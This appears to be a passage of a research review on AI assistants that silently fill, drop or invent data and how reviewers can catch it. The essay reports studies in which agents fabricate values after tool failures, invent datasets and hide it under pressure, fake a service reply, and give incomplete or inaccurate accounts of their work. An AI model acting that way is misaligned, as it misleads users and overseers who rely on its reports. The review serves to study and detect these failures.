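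Laban and colleagues note that the scores also depend on the setting. Their tests included documents that were on the same topic but not needed for the edits, and long chains of edits that nobody checked. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the paper, describes the work as part of an effort to develop better tests of long tasks. Models are improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 15% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored about 72%.

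### Estimates among real results

Agents that carry out whole research projects also encounter missing values, which may be results that another team measured. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to each of eight combinations of model and agent software. They examined all 800 runs with the help of an AI judge that could read the code, data and logs as well as the final report.

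In one run, MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several studies of weight gain into one estimate (a meta-analysis). One source's numbers were in images of tables that the agent's tools couldn't read, and the tool that fetched the page returned a message that it could not fabricate or estimate the figures. The agent then estimated them itself. It assumed that the untreated group had gained about 2,800 grams, worked out averages for the other groups from fragments of the text, and pooled these with averages that other trials had reported.

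It calculated effects with confidence intervals and p-values from the combined data. At a dose of 15%, it reported a significant negative effect with a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A slightly different assumption about the missing figures might have made the effect non-significant. As with any single imputation, the result also looked more certain than it was.

The agent did label this step "reconstruction" and had at one point refused to make up numbers, so Fei and colleagues describe the case as borderline. They still classify it as invented results because the main conclusion depended on the estimates. The label would have given readers some warning, but anyone who saw only the pooled effect and its p-value would have had none.

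In another run, the same model compared different agencies' ratings of companies' environmental and social records. It tried and failed 25 times to open pages on Volkswagen's website that might have contained the ratings. Its report still listed six ratings for the company and cited a web page it had never opened. Fei and colleagues couldn't trace the numbers, which may have come from a search result or from the model's memory. The agencies disagreed more about Volkswagen than about any other company in the data, so the untraced row strongly influenced the comparison.

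Invented results were much rarer in some models than in others. Each combination completed 100 runs, and the judge found invented results in 3 of them for Claude Opus 4.8, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for Qwen3.7-max. These counts include made-up metrics and charts as well as missing data that the agent filled in. The judge makes mistakes. On 50 runs labelled by human experts, it found 81% of the failures the experts had identified, and the experts had also identified 85% of the failures it reported.

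### How often does the user hear about a change?

None of these studies directly measures how often an assistant changes data without reporting it. Gu and colleagues scored answers, Bendinelli and colleagues scored predictions made using the repaired data, and Laban and colleagues scored the edited files. An assistant that dropped 50 rows would get the same score whether or not it reported dropping them.

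The eye-clinic researchers compared Claude's summaries with its logs line by line and found that the numbers matched in nearly all runs. This suggests that copying errors were rare, but a summary can correctly state that an analysis covered 5,794 eyes without mentioning that 184 others should have been included. Nothing in the runs suggests that Claude noticed this exclusion, so it could hardly have reported it.

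Fei and colleagues came closer by comparing reports with the files behind them. In 72% of the runs, the code didn't match the method described in the report, and in 61% the report contained claims that the judge couldn't trace to anything the agent had run. But these figures cover every kind of claim in a research paper, including false claims about results where no data had changed. In one example, GPT-5 Mini reported that a smaller version of a neural network would use half as much energy, although the agent's own data gave the same figure for both versions.

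The earlier study of agents that damaged databases did check whether the final report mentioned the damage, but it covered accidents and its test was lenient. If the same test were used for a cleaning request, "I cleaned the salary column" would count as a full account of 300 lost salaries.

A direct measurement would need a list of every difference between the source file and the data the assistant used in its calculation, including values the program skipped. Researchers could then check the reply for each difference and report the share it left out. For the staff list, a reply that mentions the 50 blanks but not the 250 entries of "80k" would have left out five sixths of the missing values.

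## Why do assistants fill or remove gaps instead of reporting them?

Few of the tests in the previous section looked for causes, so most of the evidence about causes comes from related experiments. In these, researchers broke an agent's tools, set tasks that nobody could honestly finish, or withheld a fact needed for the answer. A single silent change can have several causes.

### Partial data passes for complete data

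An assistant can't report a gap it hasn't detected. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied this by deliberately causing failures in tools, which are anything an agent can call while it works, such as a command that reads a file or queries a database. The study gave 30 tasks to agents built on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Across 2,100 runs, one tool in each task had one of nine faults. A separate model compared every final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

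| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

All four agents did worst with partial data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a revenue table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows, when the correct total was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a strong word for this, since the agent added up real figures. It made the same mistake as someone who averages 700 salaries from a staff list of 1,000 and presents the result as the average for everyone.

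The 38.3% rate probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had only one row to return. Kaynar and colleagues group malformed output with partial data as a cause of fabrication, but malformed output led to little more fabrication than a denied permission did, so their conclusion rests mainly on partial data. They also found that the type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%.

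Agents fabricated answers less often when they had retried more, the opposite of what we would expect if repeated failure led them to invent answers. Among faults that never cleared up, 20.7% of runs ended in a fabricated answer when the agent repeated the failing call at most once, 11.9% when it repeated the call twice, and 7.0% when it repeated it three or more times. These figures don't prove that retrying makes an agent more honest, because the retry counts include only calls that visibly failed, and a call that returns half the rows looks like a success. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer, which raises the rate for the group with the fewest retries. When a tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

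Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the tool returned, at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated 35.2% of answers after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 25% of answers after partial data and none after the unavailable message. The smallest Llama model fabricated 37% and 33%, so it often made up an answer even when the tool had clearly reported a failure.

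Other results also suggest that the main problem with partial data is that agents don't notice the gaps. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value cut fabrication from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but the rate after partial data went from 38% to 40%. When the models couldn't write out their reasoning, the partial-data rate rose to 52%, which suggests that reasoning sometimes helps them notice a gap. Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model supervise the agents, which reduced fabrication overall but lowered the partial-data rate only to 32.1%. The supervisor stepped in only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of 324 partial-data runs.

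### Faults that arrive marked as successes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), the other main experiment on failing tools, used single values instead of tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool to look up facts such as an account balance in fictional company systems, but the tool never returned a usable answer. Replies counted as dishonest if they stated a value without a warning, or if they declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a policy against sharing balances. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of replies to the 688 questions in the main analysis were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure.

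| What the tool returned | Status the tool gave | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Text that stopped before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The study's most reliable result is the difference between the last row and the others, which held under every prompt in that comparison. The size of the first figure is less informative because the study counted repeating "REDACTED" as though it were the balance as fabrication, although this would mislead few people. The study tested each kind of failure on only 86 questions. A model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, and one person checked a sample of 30.

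The two studies seem to disagree about data that has been cut short, which led to 38.3% fabrication in one and 3.5% dishonesty in the other. The difference probably comes from what remained after the cut. In the test with single values, the text stopped before the value, so Gemini had nothing to answer with. In the test with tables, agents could still add up the remaining rows. The staff list is like the second case, because pandas still averages the remaining salaries.

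Sethi and colleagues also showed that Gemini could usually recognise an unusable value. When they added an instruction to begin every reply with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the replies that changed, 92 improved and one got worse. Instructions to verify the data that gave no way to declare failure left 4.5% and 6.5% of replies dishonest. The researchers also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, 24.7% of replies were dishonest.

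Both studies changed one thing at a time and compared the answers with a known truth, so the evidence for this cause is good. Its main weakness is that neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least in the first study, still did so in 27% of its partial-data runs.

### A finished result counts as success

If developers and users judge an assistant by whether its program runs, code that hides a problem can look better than code that stops with an error. Jamie Twiss described an example in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. Twiss asked several coding assistants to fix a program that failed because it used a column that didn't exist in the data. No change to the code could supply the missing column. Newer models substituted the row index, a number marking each row's position, so the program ran but its output was meaningless.

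Twiss attributes this behaviour to training on user approval. Users who accept code because it runs may be training the model to write code that runs, whether or not the results are right, particularly if they can't judge the numbers it produces. The explanation is plausible, and it would also account for an assistant that adds `errors='coerce'` after "80k" causes an error. But the test shows only what the models produced, not what in their training led them to produce it, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

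Twiss's prompt forbade explanations, so a model that followed it could not tell the user that the column was missing. The model could still have let the program stop with an error, so the prompt doesn't fully excuse the substitution. But the models' silence is weak evidence of what they would do for a user who allowed them to comment.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests such pressure with 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly. In the three missing-data tasks, the data file was empty or nearly so, and the right response was to say so and stop. The standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each missing-data task three times with that prompt and three times without it.

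| Outcome | With the pressure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Did not disclose the invention | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure to deliver a finished report had almost no effect on whether the models invented data, but it made them much more likely to admit it. Yang and colleagues write that every model generated data in all three tasks, but their counts show this in only slightly more than half the runs. Making up a whole file is also a far larger step than filling a few cells. Still, the comparison shows that a user or developer can cause a model to leave invented data undisclosed by asking for a finished report no matter what.

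Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining cases of invented data come from training that rewards continuing over stopping. They cite earlier research but didn't train any models to test this, so it is still a hypothesis. Their test of the prompt is stronger evidence, although it covers only three tasks.

According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Greater ability therefore doesn't guarantee better reporting, but instructions can improve it without retraining.

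### Problems that models identify and pass over

An assistant can also identify a problem and continue as if it hadn't. Yang and colleagues call this "identification bypass" and describe two cases in detail.

In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate how much advertising raised a retailer's sales. The company set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so shops that were already doing well advertised more. A simple comparison would therefore credit the advertising with sales that had other causes. In a code comment, Gemini considered a technique for dealing with this (an instrumental variable), but it then used an ordinary regression. It reported a return on advertising of about 1,099% and didn't disclose the problem.

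In the second, Kimi 2.5 Pro had measurements of how fast a flame travels at different pressures. The speed should have fallen steadily according to physics, but at about 82 kilopascals it jumped from roughly 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres a second. Kimi split the data at the jump and fitted a curve to the cleaner part, which matched almost perfectly (an R-squared of 0.9991). Its report disclosed the jump but presented it as a change between two kinds of combustion, giving four physical explanations and never considering a measurement error.

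An assistant could easily do something similar with the staff list, writing the comment "some salaries are text" above a line that converts them with `errors='coerce'`, then replying only that the average is 54,286. In the earlier cleaning test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly identified implausible fish consumption in landlocked countries, which was correct, but then "corrected" it with an arbitrary factor.

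The evidence here is weaker than for partial data. Two cases can't show how common the pattern is, and the researchers who designed the tasks also labelled the runs, without measuring how often their labels agreed. A comment is also an uncertain guide to what a model has worked out. Gemini's comment was a question about a method, not a conclusion that the ordinary regression would be wrong. The cases do show that better detection alone won't solve the problem, because an assistant may detect a fault and still leave it out of the reply.

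### Defaults fill in unstated facts

Some gaps are in the request instead of the file. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about Indian mutual funds where the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. In one task, an investor asks how much money a sale would bring in. If the investor lives abroad, the fund has to withhold tax, so the correct amount is 536,350 rupees. An assistant that assumed the investor lived in India would answer 552,835 rupees, about 16,500 too much.

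When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned the gap. This is much like filling a blank with the most common category, except that the filled value is only an assumption inside the calculation and never appears in a cell. Users' own words don't always prevent such assumptions. In another experiment, people wrote that they had "been investing" since 2021, and some models silently calculated the return on a single payment made that year.

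Models sometimes had the relevant fact but didn't use it. In one set of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's foreign residency in all 15 cases but repeated a calculator's figure for residents in 14. GPT-4.1 gave the correct 30% withholding rate when the researchers asked for it, but quoted the amount before tax in all 10 runs of the full task. When the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax, it applied the rate every time.

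The newer agents GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, looking up the necessary facts without a reminder and answering correctly in all 20 of their runs. Yadav and colleagues had chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for the main experiment because those models failed in earlier trials, so the experiment shows how the mistake happens, but its high failure rates don't measure how often assistants make it. The newer agents also only had to find facts that were on file. An agent that looks things up could recover the 250 salaries typed as "80k", but the 50 blank salaries in Office A are not in the file.

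A vague column name can lead to the same kind of assumption. Yadav and colleagues asked three older models for figures such as the net inflow into a type of fund (money invested minus money withdrawn). The models received a single record, whose only figure was labeled "growth" and measured the change in the fund's total assets. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, which made the inflow 2.9 times too large. On the 14 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the three models gave wrong answers 96 times out of 126 when they had one ambiguous record, and 7 times when they had all the candidates with clear labels. Across a larger set of 162 answers, the models asked the user a question only once. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times out of 126 on the same test and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question.

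Asking questions also has drawbacks, which may be one reason developers tolerate defaults. The researchers instructed a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare what the user asked for with what each column measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. When the data was clearly labelled and no question was needed, the model still asked one in 21 of 53 cases. People who upload a staff list and get a question about every column may soon stop using the assistant.

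### Deception, habit or misplaced helpfulness?

A user who discovers a silent change may feel deceived, but deception in the ordinary sense requires an intent to mislead. An assistant might instead produce a complete table out of habit, because training has rewarded complete tables. It might also be making a misguided attempt to help by sparing the user a question or a warning that the prompt seemed to discourage. The labels "dishonest" in the study by Sethi and colleagues and "fabricated" in the study by Kaynar and colleagues describe an answer without specifying the motive. The American rule on research misconduct similarly distinguishes misconduct from honest error.

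Deception doesn't explain the partial-data cases well. An agent that never notices that half the rows were lost has nothing to conceal, and telling agents to be honest made no difference in such runs. Misplaced helpfulness explains the missing-data tasks better than deception does. Most of the models that hid their invented data did so under a prompt that prohibited reporting failure, and nearly all disclosed it once the researchers removed the prohibition. Models trying to mislead their users would have had little reason to change their behavior when the prohibition was removed.

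The hardest cases to excuse involve invented evidence. Yang and colleagues asked Kimi 2.5 Pro to turn a laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. The notebook marked some steps as not fully written down, but Kimi filled them in with a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions a minute and a specific solvent, and credited these details to a "literature correlation" step. In another task, Qwen3.5 had no access key for an outside service, so it made up a reply from the service, including a message number, and reported its analysis as though the call had succeeded.

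A person who did either of these things would be lying. A language model might do them out of habit, because real procedures cite their sources and real replies carry message numbers, so text that imitates them will include both. The output looks the same whether the model is lying or following habit. Researchers could test which it is by keeping the task the same and varying whether the user can check the result. If a model concealed more when it was less likely to be caught, habit would be a poor explanation. The experiments described here varied the faults, the prompts and the available facts, but not the chance of discovery.

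## Why are partial changes harder to spot than an invented dataset?

A user's chance of discovering a silent change depends on how much of the data the assistant altered and where the user looks. If the assistant replaces the staff list with an invented one, a user who looks up almost any colleague will find that person missing. If it instead fills the 50 blank salaries in the real list, all the people and offices are still correct, and so are the other 950 salaries.

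### How many cells would a reviewer have to check?

Suppose a reviewer picks cells at random from the assistant's table and compares each one with the source file. If f is the share of cells that differ from the source, the chance that a randomly chosen cell is unaltered is 1 − f. The chance that k cells, picked independently, are all unaltered is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one altered cell is:

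1 − (1 − f)^k

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − f)^k must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or about 3/f when f is small.

| Example | Share altered | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dataset | 100% | 1 |
| Staff list with 300 salaries filled in | 30% | 9 |
| Staff list with 50 salaries filled in | 5% | 59 |
| Staff list with 10 salaries altered | 1% | 299 |

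At half a minute each, 9 checks take less than five minutes and 299 take about two and a half hours. In a short file, the reviewer can skip cells already checked, which reduces the 299 to about 260. But if only one of 1,000 salaries is wrong, the reviewer needs to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

The first row applies when every invented value is wrong. If an assistant invented the staff list and gave each person a salary of either 40,000 or 80,000 at random, about half the salaries would be right by luck, and the reviewer would need 5 checks.

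The percentages also apply only if the reviewer checks just the salaries. The 300 filled salaries are 30% of that column but 15% of the cells in a table that also has an office column, so a reviewer who picks from both columns needs 19 checks. In a table with 20 columns, the filled salaries would be 1.5% of the cells, and the reviewer would need 199 checks.

Changes to a small share of the data can matter and still be hard to find. In the British Covid-19 database, the program's misreading of entries such as "<5" would have lost about 6% of the troponin results, all of them healthy ones. A reviewer would have needed 49 random comparisons to be 95% sure of finding one of the lost results. Even after 100 comparisons without a discrepancy, about 3% of the cells could still be wrong.

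### Why people catch less than the formula predicts

The formula assumes a reviewer who has the source file, picks cells at random and recognises every difference. Few users work like this. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes people with little charting experience using ChatGPT to make charts. Some were sceptical, and one said ChatGPT can "misrepresent data", but the researchers saw only three attempts to verify any data. More often, participants left the checking to ChatGPT or assumed the output was reliable. Several said they trusted it because the charts looked clear.

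Motivated reviewers also miss many flaws. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in eight data analyses by Llama 3.1 70B. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. The participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. They were better at noticing a mistake in the text than something the analysis had left out. For example, when the AI chose new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one it should have added.

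Virk and Liu then split the explanations into separate steps and tested them on new participants. Eight of the nine who saw this version of one task noticed that the AI had tested a single price instead of the whole range it was asked about, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the steps also came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. These groups are small, and the flaws were poor choices of method, not altered cells. The participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because the researchers had corrected the explanations to match the code, whereas a silent change never appears in the explanation.

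People who check the data tend to look for odd values, and filled values are rarely odd. If a program copied an average salary of 54,286 into 300 cells, the repetition would stand out when the user sorted the column. If it drew a different plausible salary for each person, sorting would not reveal the filled values. This random variation makes filled data less misleading, but it also removes the most visible sign that values were filled.

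Expectations can also make changes harder to spot. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites research in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. It also describes a study of 22 analysts checking AI-generated analyses, in which those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on the written explanation or went back to the original data when they weren't sure where an intermediate result had come from. Going back to the data is more useful for finding silent changes.

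Manual checking can catch these errors, but it takes effort. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how language models guess a writer's age, discloses that AI tools used in the project silently altered an answer key and invented a quotation. Manual checks caught both before publication.

### Correct answers with records missing

A reviewer who checks only what the assistant returned can't find what it left out. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 configurations of AI models on 70 requests that professionals wrote about complete workbooks and CSV files. An attempt passed only if it met every point on an expert's list, and for 39 of the requests the list required a full set of items with nothing extra. The best configuration, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts.

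One request asked which leases had a rent discount about to end or a break clause that the tenant could still use to leave early. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six leases, all correct, but left out three that qualified only through a break clause. The workbook listed those three on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes a medical study used for patients who hadn't left home in over four weeks. It gave three of the eight codes, each with the correct value.

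Such answers have high precision, because everything returned is correct, and low recall, because much of what should be there is missing. A reviewer could compare all six leases with the workbook and find no mistake. In the formula, f is zero for the returned leases, so the chance of catching an error is zero however many of them the reviewer checks. Garre and colleagues picked these attempts to illustrate kinds of failure, so the examples don't show how common omissions are.

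*EHR-Complex* (2026), a test of AI agents on hospital records, includes a similar case. An agent was asked which types of insurance were most common among patients who had been admitted with a particular diagnosis and had a particular laboratory test during a later admission. It assumed that "later" meant within 30 days and added that condition to its query. It counted two patients with Medicaid and one with private insurance. The correct counts were six with Medicare, six with Medicaid and two with private insurance. The three patients it counted did qualify, but Medicare, which tied with Medicaid as the most common type, was missing from the answer.

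To find an omission, the reviewer has to pick records from the source file and look for each one in the data the assistant used. The same formula then applies. If the calculation left out 300 of 1,000 employees, nine employees picked at random from the source file give a 95% chance of including someone it left out. The reviewer has to look for the salary as well as the person, because in the staff list example the table still has all 1,000 rows after the conversion.

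An assistant's statement that something is missing needs the same check. In a third GDP.xlsx task, GPT-6 Astra reported that a workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification, but another tab did.

### Can a second AI model find what is missing?

Users might ask another model to review the result, but models are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that review AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error, and gave the reviewing model the consultation transcript. They then measured how often the model scored the flawed copy below the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

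Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers didn't solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an added statement gives the model text to check, whereas an omission doesn't. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of the two versions they tried still missed most of the notes with omissions, catching 36.9% of them and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the sound notes.

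Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. This seems to conflict with Virk and Liu's finding that people overlook missing elements. A likely reason for the difference is that physicians know what a medical note should contain, while the marketing professionals were judging methods they didn't use themselves.

The same paper gives a reason to compare with the original data rather than someone's tidied version. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' notes as the standard for a complete record, but when they checked 98 of these notes against the transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the larger set.

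For a table, a short program can match each row of the source file with the row the assistant used and list every cell that differs, so random sampling is unnecessary. The user still has to read the list. If the assistant converted values like "80k" to numbers like 80,000 and also filled the blanks, the list would contain 250 harmless conversions and 50 estimates.

### Gaps in a "balanced" panel

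A reader who knew the source once found thousands of silent changes made by a person using Excel. In 2023 the *Journal of Cleaner Production* published a paper on green innovation and patents in 27 countries from 1990 to 2018. The paper described its data as "balanced panel data", meaning a value for every country in every year, and a table gave 783 observations for each variable, which is 27 countries times 29 years.

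A PhD student in economics was working with the same data and knew that it had large gaps. According to *No data?*, an article on Retraction Watch, a website that reports on flawed and withdrawn research, the student wrote to the first author, Almas Heshmati, who explained the method and shared the spreadsheet. Heshmati had selected two to four values next to a gap and dragged them across it so that Excel's autofill continued the trend. When this produced negative numbers, he replaced them with the last positive one.

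For some countries with no values for a variable, Heshmati had copied another country's. He used the Netherlands' figures for New Zealand, the United Kingdom's for the United States, and Japan's for Iceland. Most of these pairs are adjacent in an alphabetical list.

In *How (not) to deal with missing data*, the economist Gary Smith put the number of filled values at nearly 2,000, or 13% of the data. At that rate, a reviewer comparing random cells with the original sources would have needed 22 checks for a 95% chance of finding a filled value. But the gaps were very uneven. An index of intellectual property rights lacked 79% of its values, so two checks in that column would have given about the same chance, while a reviewer who checked only a complete column would have found nothing.

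The student didn't need to check a sample of values, because the sources could not have produced a complete table. Someone who read only the article would have had no reason to doubt its 783 observations, and it had passed peer review.

Heshmati told Retraction Watch he had unintentionally left out the explanation while writing the paper and took full responsibility. He defended filling the gaps because the alternative was to drop several countries and years, and said "balanced" referred to the final dataset. Experts objected most strongly to the failure to disclose the filling and to copying values between countries. Andrew Harvey, a professor of econometrics at Cambridge, said estimating values between known ones was bad practice but not dishonest if the authors mentioned it.

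The journal retracted the paper in May 2024. Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls paper by economist who failed to disclose data tinkering* quotes the notice, which states that nobody had tested how the filled values affected the results and that the findings might be biased. The notice describes continuing trends from three consecutive values but doesn't mention copying between countries, so anyone who read only the notice would have an incomplete account. The same dataset also supported a 2020 paper in another journal, which mentioned neither the gaps nor the Excel operations.

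### Entries that the source doesn't contain

Checking source records against the finished dataset reveals omissions but not additions, because added records aren't in the source. To find additions, the reviewer has to pick records from the finished dataset and look for them in the source.

An unresolved dispute over a 2025 paper in *Ecological Economics* involves comparing its data with their stated source. The paper linked national innovation to lower carbon emissions, using Global Innovation Index scores for a reported 229 countries between 2013 and 2020. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating apparent data mismatch in climate study* reports that the published index covered only 126 to 143 economies in those years. An academic who examined the dataset complained to the editors in October 2025 that around 80 entries didn't correspond to the index, that many of these had identical scores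 within a given year, and that the paper disclosed no other source.

The complaint alleges misconduct. The authors deny it and told Retraction Watch that "no data has been fabricated" and that documents they had sent to the editor would show this. They declined to explain the difference publicly while the journal was reviewing their answer, so it is not publicly known where the entries came from or whether there is a legitimate explanation.

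The mismatch was easy to find by checking the dataset's countries against the index. If 80 of 229 countries have no entry in the index, looking up seven at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing. Counting the countries is even quicker. But someone who only checked that each country in the index appeared in the dataset could have found nothing wrong.

### Do repeated runs expose silent choices?

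Running the same request through an AI assistant several times takes little effort and no knowledge of the source. If the answers differ, the assistant must have made different choices.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tried this with 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. They ran each combination of settings ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

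The programs nearly always produced files in the right format, but the results varied even between runs with identical settings. Much of the variation came from how the programs prepared the data. Some left out files or read years differently, and some kept records with no organisation named while others lost them, so the estimates fell into distinct clusters. Most runs still found no significant relationship, but a few suggested one. Cui and Alexander recommend running such analyses many times, with models from at least two companies.

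*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs in which four AI models analysed three datasets. One dataset was used to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Runs with the same data and question reached opposite conclusions. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The runs that passed still disagreed, so much of the disagreement came from choices that a reviewer could defend. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was also 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that pushed hardest for supporting evidence than with the most sceptical one.

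Differing answers show that some choice matters, but finding it means reading the code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined the code and reports of 204 of the football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another 19 by human teams. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, although the standard instructions required the models to document every choice, including how they treated missing data. The figure is uncertain, because a different model reading the same material found roughly twice as many unreported decisions.

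A checklist based on the fixed list that Bertran's team used would have missed 60% of the most frequent decisions that Balaji and colleagues found. One choice associated with an analysis's verdict was how it handled players with no skin-tone rating. The researchers didn't assign the choices at random, so this association doesn't prove that the choice changed the verdict.

Repeated runs fail when the assistant makes the same choice every time. Let p be the share of runs that make a particular silent change. The chance that r independent runs include at least one with the change and one without it is:

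1 − p^r − (1 − p)^r

With five runs, the chance that the results differ is 94% if half of all runs make the change, 41% if nine in ten do, and zero if they all do. In the eye-clinic test, six independent runs lost the same 184 eyes. An assistant that always converts salaries with `errors='coerce'` will report 54,286 however often the user asks, and the agreement will make the figure look more reliable than it is. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if most runs make the same mistake. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk, but Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots because of their training data.

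Runs can also give the same answer while using different data. If the user asks only for the pay gap between the two offices, a run that drops 300 people and a run that drops 50 both report 40,000. The user could find the difference by comparing how many salaries each run used.

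## What may an assistant change on its own, and how should it report the changes?

Someone who writes "clean this data" asks for changes without naming any. The request clearly covers some repairs, such as fixing 250 salaries in a staff list so that software can add them up. It less clearly covers filling 50 blanks with estimates, because the user may have those salaries in another file. The user of the staff list asked only for the average salary, not for any changes, but the assistant can't calculate it without deciding how to treat both faults.

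*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) sorts possible changes by the evidence for them. A safe repair has support from a rule, a document or a check that a program can run directly, such as putting dates into one format or replacing a documented placeholder code with a blank. A conditional repair depends on an assumption that the assistant must state, such as the unit of a measurement. When the evidence is weaker than that, the assistant can flag the value, keep it as possibly genuine, refer it to a person or reject the repair. Replacing a value only because it is extreme belongs in this last group. By these definitions, reading "80k" as 80,000 is a safe repair, or very close to one, and filling the 50 blanks with 40,000 is conditional.

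### Repair, report or ask first?

The simplest position is that the assistant should make whatever repairs it thinks best, because that is its job. People delegate cleaning to avoid thinking about it, and many of them know less about missing values than the assistant does. Most conversions also lose no information.

Letting an assistant repair data freely can introduce hidden bias. The staff list gives an average of 54,286, 61,053 or 40,021, depending on how a program treats "80k" and the blanks, and a user who receives only one of these figures can't tell which treatment produced it. Free repair is easy to defend for changes that anyone could reverse and that can't affect an answer, such as writing unambiguous dates in one format, but hard to defend for estimates, which look like recorded values once they are in the table.

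Under a second position, the assistant may make the same repairs but must report all of them. The usual objection is length, because listing every altered cell in the staff list would take 250 nearly identical lines, which few people would read. The assistant can instead group the cells by rule, which reduces the list to one line, and put the details in a separate file. Grouping doesn't work when a language model has judged each record separately, for example by assigning 1,000 job descriptions to departments, because there is no rule to group by.

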